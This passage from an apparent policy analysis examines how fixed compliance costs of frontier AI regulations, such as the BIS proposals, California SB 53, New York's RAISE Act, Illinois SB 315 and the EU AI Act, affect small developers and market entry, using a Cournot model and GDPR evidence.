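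BIS also wrongly assumed that an entity with a lot of money could not be small. It concluded that the rule would reach only entities with "large monetary and computational resources", and that these were not small entities. Developer A can afford to rent the computers. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million chip-hours on chips that sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that is about $140 million, or 7% of what A has raised. A could cross the threshold and still legally be a small business. BIS did not consider labs with plenty of capital and no revenue, although Safe Superintelligence had announced its first $1 billion in funding a week before the proposal.

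The certification also did not address universities separately, even though the proposal's definition of "company" covered academic institutions and research centres. This probably made no practical difference in 2024, when no university was training models at anything near that scale.

A more serious gap for barriers to entry is that BIS counted only the companies that exceeded the thresholds when it published the proposal. The rule would also have bound companies that planned to exceed them within six months, which are the most likely new entrants. Unlike companies that might train a frontier model one day, these would have been subject to the rule, so the RFA's focus on regulated firms was no reason to leave them out.

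BIS acknowledged that the number of companies would grow as the technology advanced, but said the Commerce Secretary would update the technical thresholds, which might limit the growth. This expectation was reasonable because the executive order required the updates, but it made the certification depend on decisions that nobody had yet made. The order ended a little more than four months later.

Even so, the conclusion was probably right. If 15 companies shared the 5,000 hours equally, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or roughly two months of one person's time. At $157 an hour, the rate the Commerce Department used for lawyers in another proposal that year, each company would pay about $52,000, less than 0.05% of the cost of the training run in A's case. BIS could have argued that the reports would be cheap for anyone able to train such a model, small or not. That would have been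 a much stronger basis for the certification.

Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, also thought the burden was light, describing it as little more than an email or two to the government every few months. But he noted that BIS could ask about more than the topics it listed, so the burden could have grown. In their comments, Anthropic asked for reports twice a year instead of quarterly and for more time to answer, and OpenAI asked BIS to collect only standardised information. Neither objected to mandatory reporting itself. Both were established companies with staff to handle the questions, so their acceptance is weak evidence about how a 40-person lab would have coped.

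Bullock expected some version of the rule to take effect unless the next administration dropped it. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. BIS never issued a final rule, so no court reviewed the certification.

### The 2024 cloud proposal

The Commerce Department had to do much more analysis for its proposal of 29 January 2024, because it applied directly to small firms. The proposal covered American providers of infrastructure as a service (processing power, storage or networks that customers rent over the internet). Providers would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers, make sure foreign resellers did the same, and certify every year that their checks were up to date. They would also have had to tell the department when a foreign customer used their computers to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

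The department published an initial regulatory flexibility analysis with the proposal in the Federal Register (2024), but it could not say how many small providers there were. It believed that four large companies dominated the market, and for the rest it used census data on telecommunications resellers. About 99% of the roughly 1,800 resellers had fewer than 500 employees, but the department had no data on how many of them resold cloud computing.

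This uncertainty also affected the cost estimates. The low estimate assumed that 20 of 25 potentially affected companies would set up the identity checks, while the high estimate assumed that all 1,837 potentially affected companies would. The estimated total ranged from about $270,000 to $171.7 million a year, a more than 600-fold difference. The cost for each company varied much less, from around $13,500 to $93,500 a year, so most of the range came from not knowing whom the rule covered.

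The high estimate for one company consisted mostly of two items. Verifying 1,000 new accounts at 20 minutes each would cost about $39,000 a year, and revising the programme three times a year would cost slightly more. The verification cost depends on how many customers a company signs up, while the revision cost would be the same for ten new customers as for ten thousand.

The department rejected an exemption for small providers because, it argued, attackers could move to the exempt companies and use them to attack everyone else. That is a good reason not to exempt small firms completely, and it applies to any safety rule aimed at a risk that does not shrink with the size of the firm. However, the only other options in the analysis were to do nothing, which the executive orders ruled out, or to adopt the rule as proposed. The department did not discuss giving small providers a later deadline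 or a simpler identity check, although section 603(c) suggests both kinds of relief.

The proposal let any provider apply for an exemption if it ran an approved programme to prevent abuse of its service. i2Coalition is a trade group whose members are mostly small and medium-sized hosting, cloud and domain-name companies. In *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), it argued that the exemption would be more work than the identity checks themselves, had no timetable for decisions, and could be revoked at the department's discretion.

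The i2Coalition also thought that the department had counted the wrong industry. It pointed to code 518210, computing infrastructure, which had more than 17,000 entities in 2021 census data, nearly ten times the department's high estimate. BIS used the wider group that contains this code in its reporting proposal seven months later. The larger figure is probably too high, because the code also includes data-processing firms that do not rent out computers. But telecommunications resellers were an odd group to count when looking for small cloud companies, and the department admitted that it did not know how many of them belonged in the analysis.

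Some of the group's objections were about uncertainty more than cost. It argued that the definition of a cloud service was vague enough to include blogging platforms, and that the proposal set no clear standard for an adequate identity check. With fines of up to $250,000 per violation, a company without a compliance department would have to choose between checking every customer thoroughly and accepting the legal risk. The group also said that providers could not see what customers ran on their servers, so they could not know who was training a large model. The department planned to define such models later in what it called interpretive rules. The group objected that this would avoid notice and comment, in which case the RFA would not have required an analysis of the definition either.

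The department estimated that building an identity-check programme would take two weeks of an operations manager's time, or $9,440 at its rate of $118 an hour. One member of the i2Coalition estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of dedicated engineering work and more than $1 million, because its sign-up system was not built to collect or check identity documents.

The trade group had an interest in a high figure, and some of its evidence is weak. It compared the department's $39 per customer with a survey in which global banks spent $500 to $4,500 per client review, but reviewing a bank client is a much bigger job than checking who has rented a server. The $1 million figure comes from a single member company. Still, the department's estimate left out the cost of rebuilding a sign-up system, which many small providers would have had to do themselves or pay a vendor to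 do. Even if the member's estimate were ten times too high, the true cost would be more than ten times the department's estimate.

The proposal was still pending a year later, when the revocation of Executive Order 14110 removed the basis for its AI-training reports. The proposal's identity checks were based on a different order, which President Trump signed on the last full day of his first term.

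## Why do fixed compliance costs weigh more on small developers, and how large are they?

A fixed compliance cost is the same for every company that has to pay it, so it takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. If a frontier AI rule costs every developer $2 million a year, a developer with $30 million in revenue spends nearly 7% of it on compliance, while one with $20 billion spends 0.01%. A rule that cost every developer 1% of its revenue would not give the larger company this advantage.

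Real rules impose both kinds of cost. How much they deter newcomers depends on the proportions and on how the total compares with the other costs of entering the market.

### Which costs are fixed?

Legal work is the clearest fixed cost, since a lawyer needs about as long to read New York's law for a company with 40 staff as for one with 4,000. A safety framework has to cover the same topics whatever the developer's size. A reporting channel costs money even if nothing goes wrong, because a 24-hour deadline requires someone to be on call at weekends.

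Other costs grow with the model or its use. A more capable model takes longer to evaluate because it might be dangerous in more ways. Security costs rise with the number of employees who can reach the weights and the number of data centres that hold them, and a model with more users will probably produce more incidents to report. Even these costs have a fixed part, since a developer has to build a test before running it.

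The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, tried to separate the two kinds of cost. Its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated what it would cost developers of general-purpose models to comply with the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act. The draft required a quality management system, meaning written procedures for ensuring that a product meets the rules.

| Cost per model | Model trained with 10^24 operations | Model trained with 10^26 operations |
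|---|---|---|
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Internal evaluations | €362,500 | €644,000 |
| External evaluations | €101,000 | €410,000 |
| Total | €824,000 | €1,414,000 |

The larger model uses 100 times as much compute, but complying costs only 1.7 times as much. On these figures, even evaluations are closer to a fixed cost than a variable one. But The Future Society assumed the growth rates, including that each tenfold increase in compute would lengthen internal evaluations by a third. A model with a new dangerous ability might need far more work.

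### How a fixed cost changes the number of firms

Economists often study entry with a model named after the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot. Firms choose how much to sell, and the price falls as their combined sales rise:

*P* = *a* − *bQ*

Here *P* is the price, *Q* is the total quantity sold, *a* is the price at which nobody would buy, and *b* is how far the price falls with each extra unit. There are *n* identical firms. Each pays *F* to enter the market and *c* for every unit it sells.

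A firm that already sells *q* units gains *P* − *c* by selling one more. But the extra unit lowers the price of all its other units by *b*, which costs it *bq*. The firm therefore stops expanding when *P* − *c* = *bq*. Since the firms together sell *nq* units, the price is *a* − *bnq*, and substituting this gives

*q* = (*a* − *c*) / (*b*(*n* + 1))

Each firm earns (*P* − *c*)*q*, which equals *bq*², before it subtracts the cost of entry. Newcomers keep arriving until those earnings only just cover *F*. Setting *bq*² equal to *F* and solving for the number of firms gives

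*n* = (*a* − *c*)/√(*bF*) − 1

Now suppose a rule adds a compliance cost *K* for every firm. The cost of entry becomes *F* + *K* and nothing else in the formula changes, so the rule multiplies *n* + 1 by

√(*F*/(*F* + *K*))

The two costs have to cover the same period. A duty that costs $1 million a year for five years gives a *K* of roughly $5 million.

With *K* at $5 million, *n* + 1 falls by about 11% if entry costs $20 million and by about 0.25% if entry costs $1 billion. A market that would otherwise have nine firms loses about one of them at the lower entry cost and a fortieth of one at the higher. A market can't lose a fraction of a firm, so at the higher entry cost the rule usually changes nothing and occasionally removes a company that was barely breaking even. The gap between price and cost, *P* − *c*, widens by about 12% at the lower entry cost and 0.25% at the higher, and the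 quantity each remaining firm sells rises by the same percentage.

Having fewer firms doesn't necessarily make society worse off. In this model, a new firm takes some of its sales from existing firms, so free entry can attract more firms than is best for society.

The model also leaves out delay and legal uncertainty, which both matter for AI. A developer that spends $10 million a month on staff and rented chips loses $20 million if it has to wait two months for an auditor's report, which is four times the compliance cost in the example. A company that cannot tell what a regulator will accept may spend far more than the rule requires, or drop the product. Investors may also hold back money until the rule's meaning is clear, and that cost would not appear in any compliance budget.

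The model's assumption that all firms are identical is probably its most misleading one for frontier AI. The leading developers already employ safety researchers and lawyers, so a new rule may add little to their costs, while a newcomer would have to hire these people. Because the model ignores such differences, it can show how many firms a market will support but not which ones will survive.

### What it costs to train a frontier model

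The billion-dollar case is much closer to the position of a company that wants to train a frontier model. Heim and Koessler estimated in *Training Compute Thresholds* that a training run of 10^26 operations would have cost about $70 million in mid-2024. Chips and rents have changed since then, and developers rarely publish what they pay, so a more current figure has to come from arithmetic:

cost of the run = operations ÷ operations per chip-hour × rent per chip-hour

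A run at California's threshold would cost about $140 million with the chips and the $2-an-hour rent assumed for Developer A. With newer chips that each sustain 10^15 operations a second, it would take about 28 million chip-hours and cost about $111 million at $4 an hour. Both rents are assumptions, and a customer that wants tens of thousands of chips can probably negotiate lower ones. The run therefore plausibly costs around $100 million today, so $2 million of compliance would add about 2%.

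Besides the final run, a developer must pay for experiments, failed runs, data, researchers and the computers that serve its users. The Future Society estimated a year's staff costs for a single model at about €41 million, based on half of what OpenAI spent on staff in 2022. Safe Superintelligence had raised about $3 billion before it had a product. A reasonable figure for a serious challenger's total entry cost is therefore $1 billion. Even if entry cost only the $70 million of the 2024 estimate, a $5 million compliance cost would lower *n* + 1 by 3.4%.

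Opponents of AI rules often quote three figures that make *K* sound very large, but none comes from a rule on frontier models.

### Where €400,000 and 17% come from

Both European figures go back to a single study of the proposed AI Act. The think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone wrote the study, and the European Commission published it on 21 April 2021, according to DataGuidance's *EU* notice. The study covered high-risk AI systems, a legal category for particular uses of AI, such as grading students or deciding school admissions.

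The €400,000 figure appeared that July in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, a report by Mueller for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposal. Mueller wrote that a typical small or mid-sized company with a high-risk system would face compliance costs of up to that amount. The original researchers objected in CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021). Their study had estimated that a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. They suspected that Mueller had added the highest set-up cost to a year's maintenance, which comes to €401,400.

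So €400,000 is roughly the first-year cost of one requirement for a company that has no quality management system. A second product would cost less because the company could use the same system. Mueller defended counting this cost, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), while Commission staff said that including it would be misleading because most companies making AI systems already had a quality management system. Mueller has a point about startups, which are the least likely to have one, but the figure is a poor guide to what an average company would pay.

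The 17% figure measures compliance cost as a share of the cost of developing a high-risk system. Wu and Liu (2023) report in *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization* that the underlying example was a product that costs €170,000 to develop and €29,277 a year to keep compliant. CEPS explained that 17% was an upper bound, which applies to a company that did none of the required work already. The study also assumed that only 10% of AI systems would be high-risk. The Center for Data Innovation appears to have reached its total cost of about €31 billion by applying the 17% to all AI investment in Europe.

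The 17 per cent figure comes from a €170,000 product and would overstate compliance costs for a frontier model. Applied to a $140 million training run, it gives nearly $24 million, but writing a safety framework does not cost hundreds of times more just because the model took more chips to train.

Later publications nevertheless cite both figures without their original context. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) gives €400,000 as the highest estimate for bringing some "AI systems and models" into compliance, without mentioning quality management. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) repeats both numbers. In January 2026, an opinion piece in Fortune used the 17% figure to argue against American state laws.

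Estimates for high-risk systems vary so much that quoting any single number is risky. The consultancy Intellera (2022) calculated the AI Act's cost for the same small or medium-sized provider in four ways, with results from about €229,000, or 1.0% of revenue, to about €4 million, or 17.3%. Compliance would take the equivalent of about two full-time employees under the lowest estimate and 70.6 under the highest. The lowest also assumed help from European Digital Innovation Hubs, publicly supported centres that can share technical and legal services among small firms. More recently, The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* gave an industry estimate of €320,000 to €600,000 at first and up to €150,000 a year afterwards for a 50-person company with a high-risk product.

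### Where $344,000 comes from

The third figure, $344,000, is the average compliance cost of a deployment project at PerceptIn, a startup that made small self-driving vehicles. Wu and Liu, its chief operating officer and chief executive, compared this with an average of about $150,000 per project for research and development. Compliance therefore cost about 2.3 times as much as research and development.

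They describe three projects. In China, where no detailed testing standards existed, PerceptIn paid $25,000 a month for a site where it could test its vehicles and demonstrate them to regulators. A European city asked for a plan covering 40 risky scenarios, and each answer led to more questions. The company had budgeted 20 working days and $10,000 for this process, but it took 400 days and $200,000. In Japan, the company spent $500,000 over more than two years, largely on publicity meant to win the government's confidence.

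None of the three projects that Wu and Liu describe was in the United States, though the Fortune piece says PerceptIn faced these costs when it "set out to navigate America's artificial intelligence regulations" on a budget of $10,000. The $10,000 was for the European city, whereas the $344,000 is an average across projects. The costs also come from putting vehicles on public roads, where a regulator would want evidence of safety whether or not an AI system was driving.

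Fortune also credits Harvard Kennedy School researchers with finding that a 200% rise in fixed compliance costs would turn a startup's 13% profit margin into a 7% loss. The likely source is *Why Compliance Costs of AI Commercialization May Be Holding Start-Ups Back*, a version of the PerceptIn account in Kennedy School Review, a Harvard student publication. The result comes from a simulation with invented figures, in which a startup with $2 million in revenue has its fixed compliance cost rise from $200,000 to $600,000. The margin of the "tech giant" in the comparison falls from 22% to 20%, but that company has revenue of only $20 million, which would make it a small business under the SBA's current ceiling for software publishers.

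The simulation illustrates how fixed costs work, but it is not evidence that any rule costs $600,000. PerceptIn's experience is better evidence of the cost of uncertainty. Its European bill was 20 times the budget because nobody had settled in advance what would count as a sufficient answer. A frontier AI rule that lets developers choose their own tests could create the same problem if the regulator keeps asking for more.

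### Estimates for frontier models

Published cost estimates for frontier rules are scarce. The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2024 reporting proposal implied a cost of about $52,000 a year per company, but that figure covered only reports to the government. The Future Society, which also included evaluations and quality management, estimated that compliance would cost 1.34% of the total investment in a model trained with 10^24 operations and 0.07% for one trained with 10^26.

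The 0.07% figure is too low because The Future Society assumed that the developer buys all its chips and other hardware, and charged the whole purchase to one model. Hardware makes up about 97% of the nearly €2 billion investment. But a developer can reuse its chips for the next model, or rent chips instead of buying them. As a share of a $140 million training run on rented chips, the same compliance cost would be about 1.1%, roughly 15 times the published figure. The Future Society defends its choice by arguing that raising the capital is the real obstacle and that cloud companies often lacked large enough clusters. That was a fair argument in 2023, but charging all the hardware to one model makes the percentage a poor measure of what one more model costs.

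The compliance cost estimate may itself be too low for newcomers. It includes five extra staff for three months of internal evaluations at 10^24 operations, on top of the testing teams that The Future Society assumed every affected company already had. A new lab might not have such a team. As in the dispute over quality management systems, work that an established company already does is a new expense for an entrant. The estimate also omits the cost of protecting weights against theft and of waiting for evaluators to finish. Other assumptions raise the estimate, since it uses San Francisco salaries and allows for a model that fails its first external evaluation. The estimate comes from a memo arguing for stricter rules, which is not a neutral source, and it covers a draft that differs from the final Act and from the American state laws.

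These weaknesses matter less than they might, because the result would hold even if compliance cost ten times as much, or about $15 million. In the Cournot model, that would lower *n* + 1 by about 0.8% if entry cost $1 billion, and by about 5% if entry cost only the $140 million for a training run. Direct compliance spending is therefore unlikely to keep a well-funded company out of frontier AI. But it could easily deter a company planning to spend $5 million adapting someone else's model, if a rule applied the same duties to it.

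### What happened to entry after Europe's privacy law

Economists have used the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, to study how a costly rule affects a digital industry. The law took effect on 25 May 2018 and applied to companies anywhere in the world that handled EU residents' personal data. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store every quarter from July 2016 to October 2019. More than a third of available apps left the store when the law took effect, and the rate of new app releases fell by 47.2%.

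New apps often appeared in the data a few quarters late, which could have made entry seem to collapse at the end of the period, so the researchers compared apps from different quarters over equal lengths of time after launch. They also found that the number of new apps reaching 10,000 installations fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps. Developers evidently could not tell in advance which apps would succeed, so the law discouraged some that people would have used.

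The study's weakness is that it had no unaffected group for comparison, because almost every app developer had to obey the GDPR. Entry also fell by about half on Apple's store, which rules out a change in Google's own policies as the cause but not an industry-wide slowdown. The fall began before the law took effect, and Janßen and colleagues argue that developers anticipated the law and abandoned new projects early. Their survey of 650 German developers supports the view that the law had at least some effect. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app that was already built.

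These results are probably weak evidence about companies that train frontier models, because apps are so cheap to make. The number of apps available fell by about 32% between late 2017 and the end of 2018. In the Cournot model, a fall that large requires a compliance cost of about 1.2 times the original cost of entry. That is believable for an app built over a few weekends, but a frontier developer with an entry cost of $1 billion would have to spend nearly $1.2 billion on compliance. Compliance costs probably explain only part of the fall, since the GDPR also reduced what apps could earn from targeted advertising.

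The GDPR also affected competition through customers' choices. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the vendors that websites use for services such as advertising and audience measurement. They repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular sites during 2018, using a connection that appeared to come from France, and recorded which vendors each site contacted. A week after the law took effect, sites were using 15% fewer vendors. Sites were more likely to keep large vendors, particularly those owned by Google and Facebook, so the market was 17% more concentrated.

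Both changes had disappeared by the end of the year, except in advertising, the category regulators watched most closely. Concentration there was still 6.3% higher. The rebound is hard to interpret because regulators issued few fines in 2018 and websites' use of vendors had already been growing for years. Johnson and colleagues observed which vendors the sites used but not what the sites paid them, so they could not tell whether prices rose.

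This effect could occur in frontier AI even where compliance costs the developer little. A hospital or bank worried about its own legal risk may prefer a model from a company with a long compliance record. No estimate of the developer's costs would include the sales a newcomer loses as a result.

Other research on the GDPR found mixed effects. *How Data Privacy Regulations Affect Competition* reports that competition increased among free apps after the law but decreased among paid ones. Privacy rules may have increased competition among free apps by reducing the advantage established companies get from data they have already collected. A frontier AI rule has no obvious equivalent effect, since testing and reporting duties do not take away anything the leading developers already have.

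### Why mid-sized firms can pay the most

Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, found that the smallest firms do not spend the largest share of their budgets on compliance, as they would if fixed costs were the only factor. The researchers scored 19,636 job tasks by how closely each relates to regulation, then combined the scores with wage data from about 1.2 million American workplaces between 2002 and 2014. On their narrowest definition, the average firm spent 1.34% of its wage bill on compliance.

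Firms with around 500 employees spent the largest share, about 47% higher than that of the smallest firms and 18% higher than that of the largest. The largest firms therefore spent a share about a quarter higher than the smallest did. The pattern held among firms in the same industry and state, and it also appeared in the skills that employers asked for in 14 million job advertisements.

Trebbi and colleagues attribute the rise to exemptions that spare small firms from many rules but stop applying as firms grow. Above 500 employees, economies of scale matter more, because a large company can give the work to full-time specialists. The researchers found no evidence that inspectors were more lenient with small firms.

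The study provides weaker evidence about barriers to entry than about the burden of existing rules. It does not separately measure the one-off cost of learning the rules and setting up a compliance system, which new firms face. It also cannot capture firms that never opened, because they have no wage bill to measure. Payments to outside lawyers and consultants are left out too. Small firms may rely more on this outside help, although surveys cited in the study put such payments at under 3% of compliance costs in finance and under 9% in manufacturing.

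Even so, the pattern suggests a problem for frontier AI rules that exempt small developers. A company that has just outgrown the exemption must comply with all the rules, but it may not have enough compliance work to keep a team of specialists busy.

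## How do thresholds exempt small developers?

Frontier AI laws exempt small developers mainly through thresholds. Each law applies only above a certain amount of training compute, and three American states reserve the most expensive duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, and the first version of New York's law used training spending instead of revenue. A lab with plenty of capital but no sales counts as large under the spending test and small under the revenue test.

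### What the three measures stand for

Training compute is a proxy for danger, since models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. It is only loosely related to a developer's wealth, although a developer needs around $100 million to complete a run of 10^26 operations. After his veto, Governor Newsom convened a group of experts. They thought compute might work best as "an initial filter to cheaply screen" developers, according to the July analysis of SB 53 by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

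Training cost is compute multiplied by its price, so it partly reflects danger and partly the developer's ability to pay. SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Heim and Koessler estimated in mid-2024 that 10^26 operations cost $70 million. At that price, a developer could have used about 1.4 × 10^26 operations before the bill applied. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed cost threshold exempts larger and larger models.

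Revenue is a proxy for a developer's ability to pay and indicates almost nothing about its model. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) makes the purpose of its revenue threshold explicit by requiring the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year so that the category of large frontier developer "applies to well-resourced frontier developers". Revenue is an imperfect guide to resources because it leaves out money from investors, as do the SBA's size standards. The department could recommend a better measure, but only the legislature could adopt it.

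### Thresholds and duties in each law

The table shows which developers owe the full set of duties under each law, and which duties still apply to developers below the threshold. The New York and Illinois entries draw on the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, respectively.

| Law | Threshold for the full duties | Main duties above it | Duties that remain below it |
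|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Safety protocol before training, ability to shut the model down, outside audits, no release at unreasonable risk | None |
| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, published risk summaries, quarterly summaries on internal use | Above 10^26: basic transparency report, incident reports, whistleblower protection |
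| New York RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025 | 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Safety protocol, incident reports, no release at unreasonable risk | None |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 (in force from January 2027) | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53, plus registration and a share of the regulator's costs | Above 10^26: basic transparency report, incident reports |
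| Illinois SB 315 (in force from January 2027) | Same as SB 53 | Same as New York, plus an annual independent audit | Above 10^26: basic transparency report, incident reports, whistleblower protection |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations, or designation by the European Commission | Evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports, security | For any general-purpose model: technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data |

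Illinois is phasing in its law. The registration and whistleblower duties start in 2027, but large developers have until January 2028 to publish a framework and begin audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The revenue test matters a lot for Developer A, the invented lab with 40 staff, $2 billion from investors and no sales. If it spent $140 million training a model just above 10^26 operations, it would owe only the basic duties under the three state laws that now exist. It would have owed the full duties under SB 1047 and under New York's law as signed, because the training cost more than $100 million. It would also owe the full duties in Europe, because the AI Act has no revenue test. Developer D, with $20 billion in revenue, would owe the full duties everywhere if it trained the same model.

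The full duties have also become lighter, which helps newcomers regardless of the thresholds. SB 1047 would have allowed penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first offence and 30% for later ones, according to a September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). For a $140 million run, the maximum penalties would have been $14 million and $42 million. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

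### What a low-revenue developer still owes in California

Developer A would be a frontier developer under SB 53 but not a large one. By the time it released its model, it would have to publish a transparency report giving its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Developers commonly publish this information in a model card, a short document describing a model, and the law accepts a model card instead of a separate report.

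The lab would also have to report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. It could not retaliate against employees who manage the risk of critical incidents for reporting a serious danger, and it would have to tell those employees their rights. It would not have to write a safety framework, publish summaries of its risk assessments, send the state quarterly summaries or run an anonymous reporting channel.

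Some of these duties start when a developer begins a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, which puts it in the lower tier. However, the transparency report is due only on release, and giving outsiders the model mainly for evaluation does not count as a release. A lab like Safe Superintelligence could train very large models for years without having to produce a transparency report, although it would still have to report incidents and protect whistleblowers.

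The basic duties are also weakly enforced. SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, as do the equivalent penalties in New York. A low-revenue lab that forgot to publish its transparency report would therefore face no penalty under SB 53 itself, though California's Attorney General might try to use the state's general unfair-competition law against it. An employee who suffered retaliation could also sue a smaller developer.

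### Crossing the revenue line

A developer's tier depends on its revenue in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue. If a company's 2027 sales pass $500 million in March, it stays in the lower tier until 1 January 2028, which gives it nine months to prepare. Illinois allows another 90 days before the company has to hire an auditor.

New York gives less leeway. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state until it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The law divides those costs into "pro rata shares" but does not specify what the shares should be proportional to. If they were proportional to revenue, a company that had just crossed the threshold would pay very little. If seven companies instead split a hypothetical $7 million budget equally, each would pay $1 million, which is 0.2%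 of revenue for a newcomer at $500 million and a negligible share for Google.

### How California arrived at $500 million

In early July 2025, SB 53 applied to anyone who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. A committee then added a $100 million revenue threshold to avoid overburdening smaller startups. It took the figure from a transparency proposal that Anthropic had published nine days before the hearing.

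The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, raised the threshold to $500 million in amendments of 5 September. The committee's later analysis lists the increase among concessions to the bill's opponents, along with removing independent audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. It gives no calculation to support $500 million, so the number looks like the result of bargaining. The increase is still defensible because, if the full duties cost $5 million a year, they would take 5% of revenue for a developer at the old $100 million threshold and 1% at the new one.

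The September amendments added duties for some smaller developers and reduced them for others. The July version would have exempted companies with revenue of $100 million or less from all duties, even if they trained models above 10^26 operations. The September version created the lower tier, which gives these companies basic duties if they train such models. Companies with revenue between $100 million and $500 million gained the most, because they moved from the full duties to the basic ones.

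### Why New York changed its test

Under New York's original law, a frontier model had to have cost more than $100 million in compute. The law defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million in total on training such models, so training a single frontier model was enough to qualify. The law also covered models that cost more than $5 million in compute if they were made by distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one.

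Governor Kathy Hochul signed this version in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it to bring it closer to California's law, as Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* explains. In her signing memorandum, she objected that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

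New York seems to have adopted the revenue test along with the rest of California's definitions. In her memorandum, Hochul complained about vagueness, and matching California also lets a developer check one set of thresholds for both states. Revenue is also easier to determine than training costs because it appears in a company's accounts. A regulator would have to ask the developer for its training costs and might argue with it about which chips and prices to count.

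The amendment reduced the duties of some developers and increased those of others. Developer A went from the full duties to the basic ones. An established company with $20 billion in revenue that trained a model above 10^26 operations for $90 million would have had no duties under the original law, but has the full duties under the amended one.

### Europe's lower threshold

The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose models that cost far less to train than Developer A's $140 million run. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate text, speech, images or video. At Developer A's price per operation, that much training costs about $140,000. The developer of such a model must document it, have a copyright compliance policy and publish a summary of the training data, though the Act exempts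 many open-source models from part of the documentation.

Above 10^25 operations, or about $14 million at the same prices, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" and adds the heavier duties. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model does not pose such a risk despite the compute used. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. According to the California committee, the criteria for doing so include the model's size, its benchmark results and whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users.

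A startup with no revenue and a $14 million training run can therefore face Europe's full duties. The Act makes concessions to small firms, meaning those with fewer than 250 employees and either turnover of up to €50 million or assets of up to €43 million. But most of these concessions, such as simpler documentation, apply to high-risk systems. For many violations of the Act, a small firm's maximum fine is the lower of a fixed sum and a percentage of its turnover. The 2024 Act did not extend this rule to developers of general-purpose models, whose maximum fine is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Small developers of these models mainly get a promise of simpler ways to comply under a voluntary code of practice.

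The simplification package the Commission proposed in November 2025 would extend several of the concessions to companies with fewer than 750 employees and up to €150 million in turnover. This would matter more to a company selling hiring software than to one training large models. The proposal would not change the 10^25 presumption.

### Which companies owe the full duties now?

Published safety frameworks are the best indication of which companies SB 53 covers. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI had all published one before the law took effect, and all exceed its revenue threshold. (xAI exceeds it easily because its affiliates include the social network X.) Nvidia has also published one, so the total is seven or eight companies, at the upper end of Brookings' estimate of five to eight.

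A framework does not prove that a company has crossed 10^26 operations, because several of these companies wrote theirs voluntarily, years before any law required one. Developers seldom publish their training compute, and the press has mostly named the obvious candidates. Chip Dispatch expects OpenAI and Anthropic to register in New York (*New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026), and JURIST names the same two as examples of companies the Illinois law targets (*Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks*, 2026).

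New York's registry should soon make it clearer which companies count as large frontier developers. The state opened registration on 10 November 2026 without naming any company, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Morrison Foerster says that large frontier developers must register by 1 January 2027 and that the state must then publish a list of those that have filed. Developers in the lower tier do not register, so the list will not show how many low-revenue labs have crossed the compute threshold.

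### Who counts as the developer of a fine-tuned model?

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually with a small fraction of the original compute, to suit it to a particular task. The three state laws count the compute for both the original training run and any later "material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". This stops a developer from avoiding the threshold by training in stages. If a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 3 × 10^25 to improve it, the total is 1.2 × 10^26 and the laws apply.

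The wording is less clear when one company trains a model and another fine-tunes it. Suppose a startup downloads a model that another company trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and fine-tunes it with 10^22 more, for about $14,000. On a broad reading, the startup is now a frontier developer because its model took more than 10^26 operations in total. On a narrow reading, only the startup's own compute counts, and it has used a ten-thousandth of the threshold.

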